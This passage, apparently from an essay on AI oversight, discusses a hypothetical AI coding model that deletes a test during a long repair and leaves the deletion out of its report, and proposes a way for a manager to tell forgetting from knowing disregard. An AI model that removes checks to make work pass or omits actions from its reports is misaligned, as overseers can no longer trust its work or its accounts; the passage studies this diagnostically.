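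Even so, these explanations can be true together. A model may answer correctly when the manager asks whether it may delete tests. Six hours into a difficult repair, it may then delete one, with nothing in its written reasoning to suggest that her own answer to that question played a part. People also lose track of instructions on long shifts. The manager could have the system repeat her answer to the model just before it usually deletes the test. If the deletions stop, the model had probably lost track of what she meant. If it still deletes the test and leaves the deletion out of its report, she has good grounds for saying that it knew what she meant.
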